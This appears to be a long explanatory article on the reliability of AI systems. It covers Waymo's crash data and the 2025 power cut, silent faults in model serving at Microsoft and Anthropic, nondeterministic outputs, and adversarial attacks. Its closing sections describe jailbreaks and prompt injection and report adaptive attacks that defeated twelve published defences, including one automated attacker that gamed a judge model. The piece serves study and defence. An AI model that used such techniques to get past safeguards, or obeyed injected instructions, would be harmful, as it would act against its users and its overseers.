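The best data on driverless cars are crash rates, which measure the whole system and can't show how much its fallbacks contribute. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its own comparison with human drivers, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made a separate one. The table lists Waymo's current figures alongside those in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

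| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance | 271.3 million miles, through June 2026 | About 50 million miles, 2021–2024 |
| Comparison group | Human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same areas | Human drivers in the same places and years, 222 billion miles |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not given |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes a person would normally report to police | Not given | 68% fewer |

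The two studies agree closely on injuries, so the company's choice of method is unlikely to explain the result. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The IIHS result also varied by city, with 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

In both comparisons, the human drivers include drunk and drowsy ones. Including them makes sense for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but it means the comparisons don't show that the cars drive better than a careful, sober person. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day.

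Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did with human drivers, even though a car that brakes readily might be expected to get hit from behind more often. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of others 91% less often. The researchers judged from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and they say this method can't keep up as fleets grow.

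Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have since had trouble. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred them from freeways from November 11, 2026. Three had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, without causing a collision or injury. Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. A checker that tests only for collisions would not keep a car out of a closed lane, because the lane may be empty. To prevent this error, someone has to write a rule about closed lanes, and the car has to recognise the closure.

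### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and would wait at the intersection for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

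Waymo's (2026) filing with California's Public Utilities Commission gives the most detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, but that is the number of stops. The Voice of San Francisco reported the distinction after asking Waymo.

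The cars had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. A queue like this can grow quickly. If 12 requests arrived each minute and staff could answer 10, 60 cars would be waiting after half an hour, and the next car to ask would wait six minutes. The waiting cars also hold up traffic, which can cause other cars to need help.

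Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a single car, because other traffic can usually get around it. It works much less well when the same event makes hundreds of cars stop. A checker inside each car can't detect this problem, since it monitors only that car's surroundings. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Smith also pointed out that if the power cut had taken down the wireless network, the cars could not have received any help.

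At least three Waymo vehicles also hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transport agency. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires such lines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

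Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that a whole area has lost power. These changes should help in the next power cut, but other events can also affect many cars at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

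The power cut also raised the question of what counts as a safe fallback. Under the industry's standard levels of automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, where a person must be ready to step in. Smith has proposed a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. A useful standard would have to account for how many cars might stop at the same time.

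### Handing over to a person

A person is a good backup only if there is time to respond. A car at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres in three seconds, which is more than the 75 metres it needs to stop under firm braking. A driver who needs three seconds to look up and understand the scene therefore can't help in an emergency. Rueß and Burton make the same point about automatic emergency braking, which has to act faster than any human could. The car needs its own backup to stay safe until the person is ready.

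Remote workers have more time, because the car has usually stopped before they answer, but they must divide their attention among many cars. According to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators in March 2026 for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each car needed one minute of help every two hours, an average of 25 operators would be busy. If an emergency meant that each car needed that help every 20 minutes, Waymo would need 150 operators, more than twice as many as it had. Waymo told the city it can add operators as demand rises, but a power cut can raise demand within minutes.

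Supervisors have trouble paying attention even when the workload is light. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The National Academies note that a human controller may lose track of the situation, miss signs of danger and then do the wrong thing. A better model makes supervision harder, because the supervisor sees fewer faults and gets less practice handling them.

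An operator can also reduce human review in stages as a system builds up a record. For example, if an AI writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, the physician's role could shrink as the AI treats more patients.

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

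The first stage is the only one in which the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. The numbers of patients are also small for detecting rare errors. If physicians found no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. These limits assume that physicians notice every mistake, which becomes less likely if they approve dozens of good prescriptions in a row.

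A short list of permitted drugs might protect patients better than the reviews. If the AI could choose only from treatments applied to the skin, it couldn't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. That restriction would work like a pre-shield and wouldn't depend on anyone paying attention. It wouldn't stop the AI from choosing the wrong drug on the list or failing to notice that the rash isn't acne.

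### Can anyone specify an open road?

Rueß and Burton argue that traditional safety engineering doesn't carry over to AI systems in open environments. Designers can't list every condition such a system will meet, and conditions change after the design is finished. A proof about a car therefore applies to a simplified model of the world. The National Academies likewise note that a traditional safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, relies on defining the environment in which the system will operate.

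This is a good objection to calling a whole car verified, but it is much weaker against a narrow rule such as keeping enough distance to stop. The car can follow that rule without knowing whether the object ahead is a van, a sofa or an animal, as long as its sensors measure the object's distance and speed. Similarly, the F-16 system has saved pilots from hitting the ground, even though it can't prevent collisions with other aircraft. But a narrow guarantee is worth having only if the fallback does less harm than the failure it prevents, and designers have to check that for a whole fleet as well as for one car.

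Designers also have to decide what the system should do when its assumptions turn out to be false. In one method that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the learned controller may choose only actions that a verified strategy permits while its surroundings behave as the proof assumed. If they stop doing so, it can try other actions, and its training steers it back towards situations the proof covers. A car can also test some assumptions as it drives. If its brakes slow it at only 5 m/s² where the checker assumed 6, the checker can use the lower figure from then on and keep the car an extra 15 metres behind the one in front.

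## Faults introduced by the serving system itself

A checker that corrects its own assumptions about the brakes still depends on the computer that runs it, and a learned model likewise depends on the system that serves it. The model's answers can get worse even when nobody has retrained it and users ask the same questions as before, because the answers also depend on the router that picks a server, the compiler that turns the model into chip instructions, the caches, the operator's hidden prompt and the chips.

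Some faults in these parts cause visible outages, in which users get an error message or no response. Others silently lower the quality of the answers. The server still returns fluent text on time with a success code, so a monitor that counts errors and delays does not detect the fault.

### Two studies of incidents at Microsoft

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyses 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft platform that runs language, vision and speech models. Microsoft rates incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4. The sample contains every incident from April to June 2025 rated 2 or 2.5. Incidents rated 2.5 are as serious as those rated 2, but staff resolved them in business hours. The paper sorts the incidents into four categories.

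| Category | Typical faults | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes | 94 | 60% |
| Infrastructure | Broken machines, wrong deployment templates | 31 | 20% |
| Model configuration | Missing or wrong request headers, invalid output | 25 | 16% |
| Operations | Faulty alerts, uneven routing, problems during a release | 6 | 4% |

The inference engine is the program that loads the model's weights and runs requests. Timeouts made up about 40% of its failures and roughly a quarter of all incidents. Some long requests timed out at the front of the service even though the engine eventually finished them. Engineers reduced these failures with measures such as streaming, which keeps the connection active. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% to 0.47% in a month. The researchers chose this customer as an illustration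 but report similar improvements for others.

Five engineers divided up the incidents and labelled them. To find out how consistently they had applied the rules, the researchers labelled 31 incidents a second time and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

`κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)`

Here `p_o` is the observed agreement and `p_e` is the agreement expected by chance, about 43% for categories of these sizes. Kappa was 0.89, which corresponds to about 29 matching labels out of 31. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.75 to 1. A high kappa means that the rules were clear, but the deepest cause may still not be the one labeled. When an incident had several causes, the engineers chose the one that came first in its summary, which may sometimes have been a symptom.

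Automatic monitors detected 115 of the 156 incidents (74%) before any customer reported them. But every incident had an HTTP error code, whereas a fluent wrong answer normally comes with a success code. The 74% is therefore weak evidence of how often monitors detect a loss of quality that produces no error code.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, April 2025) covers Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Infrastructure was the most common cause of severe incidents (27.2%), followed by configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), incorrect use by customers (14.1%) and operator errors (12.7%).

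The two studies probably disagree less than these figures suggest, because Chen and colleagues had no category for the inference engine. If engineers set up too few copies of a model and requests begin to time out, Chen and colleagues would call this a configuration issue, while Ranganathan and colleagues might well call it an engine failure, since they put timeouts in that category.

The samples also differ. More than a third of the severe incidents in the earlier study were failed deployments, including problems with customers' own fine-tuned models, and many of these would never have reached an inference engine. Chen and colleagues also kept only incidents with a detailed analysis of the cause. In the later study, staff only monitored the problem in 48% of cases, and such brief problems may seldom get a detailed analysis. The platforms and years were different too, so the two studies do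 not show that engines overtook hardware as the main cause of failure between 2024 and 2025.

The earlier study did include silent failures. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned a bad result without raising an error, or a content filter malfunctioned. In a broader sample that included less severe incidents, people reported 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the gap to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service.

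### Anthropic's faults in 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's engineering account of what went wrong and why, describes three silent faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers for prompts of up to a million tokens, and from August 5 about 0.8% of requests to its model Sonnet 4 went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Because the routing was "sticky", a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

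The fault would have been hard to detect with a test in its early weeks. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 500 test questions right. That score varies by chance, with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong server and all of those answers changed from right to wrong, the score would fall by only 0.8 points. Tests that don't go through the production router can't detect misrouting.

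The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic's release process had no test for unexpected characters, which it has since added. Its general benchmarks also often missed isolated errors, because Claude often recovers from them and still reaches the right answer.

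The third fault was a compiler bug that an earlier repair had hidden. To choose a token, the server must find the most probable candidates, and the list is spread over several chips. The model computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the token that was actually most probable sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic found the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

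In late August 2025 Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidate tokens. With some batch sizes and model configurations, this method could pick entirely the wrong tokens. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

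The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and user reports looked like random variation. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

### Anthropic's faults in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, covers three changes to the software around the model. The company found no fault in its inference layer, and customers who called the models directly were unaffected.

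On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic had found in testing that the change slightly reduced the model's intelligence, but judged the shorter delay worth it. Users disagreed, and although they could have changed the setting themselves, most kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7.

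The second change, on March 26, affected the reasoning that Claude keeps from earlier steps of a task. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, its cached prompt had expired and the server had to process the whole text again. Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point to make the session quicker and cheaper to resume. But a bug made the software keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also meant that later prompts no longer matched the cache, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

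Human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed this bug. It appeared only in sessions resumed after an hour of inactivity, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, with enough surrounding code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

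The third change, in effect from April 16, was a line in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had found no loss of quality, but they did not include an evaluation that was sensitive to this instruction. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

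The shortest of the six faults lasted four days and the longest, the routing error, at least six weeks. The company responsible wrote both accounts and did not estimate in either how many wrong answers the faults caused. The accounts are still unusually useful because an outsider could not have discovered most of these causes.

### The same weights on different servers

Researchers can directly test how serving software affects a model when its weights are public. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on five serving programs and a reference program. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and had the programs always choose the most probable token. In the most extreme case, a small reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama.

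Much of that gap came from two hidden defaults in Ollama. It added an extra start-of-text marker, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalized repeated words, which hurts in mathematics because solutions have to repeat the same numbers and terms. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. The choice of program also changed how often the same model gave in to prompts designed to defeat its safety training, by up to 8.9 points, so developers can't assume that a safety result from one program holds on another.

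The Chinese lab Moonshot had similar trouble with its Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts of the same weights. Wrong sampling settings caused many of the early complaints. Prompt formatting can also cause faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, about Kimi K2's use of software tools, recommends versions of the model with updated chat templates, the patterns that mark where each message begins and ends.

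### Silent hardware errors

A chip can also calculate wrongly without reporting an error, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists ageing components, manufacturing defects and radiation among the causes. Error-correcting codes don't catch every such error, and according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), some of a chip's logic has no protection.

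The damage from a changed bit depends on which bit it is. In the 16-bit format that Anthropic's models use for probabilities, changing the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, which will rarely matter. Changing the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin every calculation that uses the number.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) distinguishes errors that have no effect on the output, crash the program, or change the output without warning. It counts any changed token as corruption, even if the meaning stays the same. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) explains that an error in one step can spread because the model bases each new token on the ones before it, and the text may drift off topic or become incoherent.

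These papers rely largely on faults that researchers injected, so they show how errors spread but not how often they occur in production. Chen and colleagues mention faulty GPUs that produced gibberish in a live service, but they give no separate count. Gibberish is also the easiest kind of error to notice. If a damaged chip only made a model choose a slightly worse word now and then, users would have no reason to suspect the hardware.

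An operator could look for such chips by running the same request on two machines and comparing the answers, but two healthy machines often give different answers too.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate, since most chat services choose at random among the probable tokens. But answers can differ even when the server always takes the most probable token, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

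A GPU adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the way it groups them can depend on how many requests are in the batch. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab argued in a September 2025 post, quoted by Willison (2025), that this is the main reason nearly all such services give varying answers. Batch size changes with the load on the server, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people sent requests at the same time.

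The rounding differences are tiny and change the output only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches, generating 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference they quickly diverged, because the model was now continuing a different text.

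Caching can also change a model's answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes a test with 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns. The requests ran one at a time, so batching could not have caused any differences. When the server recomputed every prompt, repeated runs matched in every token. When it reused cached text, Qwen2.5-7B diverged from the recomputed run in 37.4% of tasks. With weights compressed to about four bits each, a common way to save memory, the figure was 82.5%. Restoring the cache to its earlier state made the answers repeatable again. On a separate set of mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

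### Why a decision is hard to replay

Variation that leaves accuracy unchanged is harmless to most users, but it is a serious problem for an engineer trying to find out why an agent deleted the wrong file. The engineer would naturally rerun the decision and inspect each step, and Stoica and colleagues called for replayable decisions as early as 2017. The user's request contains only a small part of what an exact replay needs: the model version, the full prompt with its hidden parts, the random seed, the serving program and its settings, the batch size at each pass, the state of the cache and the type of chip.

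*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers can put a new version of a model behind an old name without announcing it. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help users notice such changes, though it doesn't let them restore the old system. Pape and colleagues want every provider to return one.

Replaying an agent's run exactly gets harder as the task gets longer. If each of the agent's calls to the model had a 5% chance of coming out differently, only about one replay in five would match the original over 30 calls. The agent's tools would also have to return the same results, which they may not do if web pages or files have changed.

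Operators can make the arithmetic repeatable by using the same order of addition for every batch size, but this is slow. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups before releasing them. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last match and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction, and only requests that require repeatability cause extra work.

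The repeatable mode has to be on when the failure happens. If an engineer turns it on afterwards, the server will give the same answer every time, but perhaps not the one the user got. Switching modes could also hide the fault. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a replay at a different size might not have triggered it.

A more practical method is to save the tokens of the original answer, feed them back to the model so that the texts can't diverge, and compare each token's probability with the one the server recorded. Small differences suggest rounding, while a very large one suggests a bug or a damaged chip. But the operator must have saved the probabilities and the user's text, and privacy rules may forbid keeping the text.

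### Canary releases, continuous tests and rollback

Since engineers often can't reconstruct a failure, they try to limit how many people a bad change reaches. In a canary release, they give the new version to a small group of users or servers first and compare it with the old one before releasing it more widely. This works well for crashes and timeouts, which show up quickly in the error counts.

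Silent faults are harder to catch this way. Anthropic already used canaries in 2025 and still released all three faults. A canary tests one change under current conditions, but the routing error became serious only after a later change to the load balancing. The deleted reasoning in 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a brief trial would have included few of them. For changes that might lower quality, Anthropic has since promised gradual releases and "soak periods", during which a new version runs for a while before it reaches more people. Useful repairs will therefore also take longer to reach everyone. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have.

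After the 2025 faults, Anthropic also decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. These tests go through the real router, caches and chips, so they can detect faults that a laboratory copy doesn't have. But they need many questions to detect a small loss. If a model normally scores 80%, an operator would need to ask each version about 1,400 questions to distinguish a three-point drop from chance at two standard errors, and about 20,000 for a 0.8-point drop. Even then, the test would miss about half of such drops. Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number needed.

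Kimi's tests for other hosts include long mathematical answers because faults in the key-value cache may not appear in short ones. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is reasonable before a release but too slow to alert operators promptly. Operators can run a short test every few minutes and the full set less often, but the short test will miss some faults.

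When an operator suspects that a change caused a fault, the quickest remedy is usually a rollback, which restores the previous version before anyone has found the exact cause. Chen and colleagues found that engineers used rollbacks in 15.2% of severe incidents, twice as often as they fixed the code. Anthropic ended the corrupted output with a rollback. As a precaution, it also rolled back Sonnet 4, where it suspected the compiler fault but had not reproduced it.

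A rollback requires the operator to know which change to undo, and in both of Anthropic's cases several changes overlapped. Restoring an old model alone could also create new faults if engineers have since adjusted the prompts and tools for the new one. A rollback doesn't repair a damaged chip. The operator has to find the machine and take it out of service, and finding it is difficult if the chip produces errors on only a few inputs and passes the routine checks.

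## Inputs designed to make the model fail

A damaged chip gives wrong answers on a few inputs by chance, but an attacker deliberately looks for or makes inputs that cause them. An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong or harmful output, without tampering with the model's weights or the serving system.

### What an attacker knows, changes and gains

A claim that a model is robust means little without a description of the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to the model.

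| Access | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, the internal values and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output |
| Black-box with scores | The probability the model gives to each label or token |
| Black-box, output only | The final label or text |

Everyone has white-box access to a model whose weights are public. Security researchers also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs leak and are then hard to replace. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power too, so they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

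The setting determines what an attacker can change. An attacker can alter every pixel of an image file slightly, or cover one patch of a road sign completely with a sticker. One who emails an AI agent's user controls only the email. The attacker might want the model to misread a sign, give instructions for making a weapon, or send a payment to the wrong account.

### Why random tests miss the worst case

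In 2013 and 2014, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. Random noise of the same size rarely had that effect, and simple arithmetic explains much of the difference.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32-pixel image by a weight of either +*w* or −*w*, then adds up the results. It labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. If every colour value changes by ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 55ε*w* (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). An attacker who knows the weights can instead move every value in the direction that lowers the total, which then falls by 3,072ε*w*.

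For a cat image with a total of 500ε*w*, random noise causes an error only if it moves the total nine times as far as it typically does, so a tester could try random noise for years without seeing an error. The attacker needs only a sixth of the permitted change to cause an error. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but they have thousands of inputs through which small changes can add up.

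### Adversarial training

One response is to train the model on the worst inputs instead of typical ones. Madry and colleagues gave this its standard form in 2018, as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

`min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]`, where every number in `δ` lies between −ε and ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `θ` | The model's weights, which training adjusts |
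| `E` | The average over the training examples |
| `x`, `y` | A training image and its correct label |
| `δ` | The attacker's change to the image, one number per colour value |
| `ε` | The largest change allowed to any colour value |
| `f_θ(x + δ)` | The model's output for the altered image |
| `L` | The loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label |

The training program can only approximate the worst `δ`. It uses the gradient to nudge each colour value in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats this perhaps ten times. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. With ten search steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

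Making a model robust to attacks requires searching for new ones during training. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers trained on a fixed set of old attacks quickly failed against new ones. Training that kept searching for new attacks gave meaningful robustness, though only against the kinds of input changes covered by the search.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how much this helps. Its main test lets attacks change each colour value in a small photograph by up to 8 of 255 levels. In May 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which copies the leaderboard, listed the highest accuracy under attack as 71.1%. The model with that score dates from 2023, and its developers added 50 million synthetic images to the training data. Carlini's *Initial Query* lists the model's accuracy on unaltered photographs as 93.27%, so the attacks make it mislabel about a quarter of the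 photographs it would otherwise label correctly.

The best 2021 model in the copy scored 66.1%. Newer entries may be missing, but a gain of five points in two years is slow for a problem with tiny images and an exactly defined attacker. These scores are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Most attacks on images follow the gradient, so a defence can look strong just by making the gradient useless. For example, a program might round each colour value to one of a few levels before the classifier processes it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

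Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences in 2018 and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They designed attacks to exploit this weakness and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and researchers have since expected new image defences to be tested against one.

RobustBench excludes types of defence that tend to hide gradients. According to the copy of its rules on Ecosyste.ms, it makes an exception for those with provable guarantees.

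### What a certificate covers

The best-known guarantee of this kind comes from randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. A slightly altered image produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much. If a label wins a share `p` of the votes, and `p` is more than half, it still wins after any change shorter than:

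`R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)`

Here `σ` is the standard deviation of the noise, and `Φ⁻¹(p)` is the value below which a share `p` of a standard normal distribution lies, which is 2.33 for 99%. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

If `σ` is 0.5 and `p` is 99%, `R` is 1.16. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, this certificate covers changing every colour value by up to 5 of 255 levels, because the length of such a change is at most 1.09. It doesn't cover changing every value by 8 levels, which has a length of 1.74, or turning one black pixel white, which has a length of 1.73. The classifier might still withstand those changes, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

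A certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so the label can still be wrong. The system also has to estimate `p` by running the classifier many times. Even if a thousand runs all give the same label, the system can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that `p` is at least 99.3%. A car that receives 30 frames a second could hardly run its detector a thousand times on each one. The change made by a sticker on a stop sign would also usually exceed `R`.

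### How attacks on language models differ

A jailbreak is a message in which a user tries to get a model to do something its provider has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against the user's interests.

Neither attack has a natural equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an input may be changed. An altered photograph of a stop sign must still look like a stop sign, but a jailbreak can be any text that gets the forbidden answer. Adversarial training therefore has no small set of changes to search, and a robustness certificate has no useful radius.

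Searching for attacks on language models is also harder, because text consists of separate tokens that can't change by a tiny amount. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a 20-token attack. Skilled people still routinely beat algorithms at attacking language models, although simple algorithms do much better than any person against image classifiers.

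It is also harder to tell whether an attack has produced harmful text than whether it has produced a wrong label. Researchers often use another model to judge whether a text is harmful, and attackers can fool that model as well. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attacker learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase many times, so those scores were not evidence about the defence.

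Prompt injection also works because a language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains. Training a model to ignore every instruction in the data would make many agents useless, since an agent that reads a software manual often needs to do what the manual says. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. Nobody has proved this, but the experiments so far mostly support it.

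### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences add wording to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and some use a separate model as a filter to look for malicious text. The rest use a secret check, such as rerunning the agent without the user's request to see whether it takes the same actions.

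The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. One was a search program in which a language model kept rewriting the attack based on the results of earlier tries, up to 800 times per scenario. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks, with 32 sessions of five tries for each example. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

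The table shows the search program's results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. An attack rate is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. The adaptive attack counted as successful in a scenario if any of up to 800 tries worked.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
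|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the untrusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

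On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios, while the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence. An engineer who ran only the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. Where the adaptive attack succeeded, it took a median of only 13 to 110 tries before the first success, depending on the model and defence.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. The filter may have stopped some attacks only because it blocks so much text, including harmless text.

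The other five defences also failed. The reported success rate for attackers against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, was 2%, and the search program raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning defeated StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case and RPO in 98% of cases. It also defeated Data Sentinel, which hides a secret key in a test prompt, in every case.

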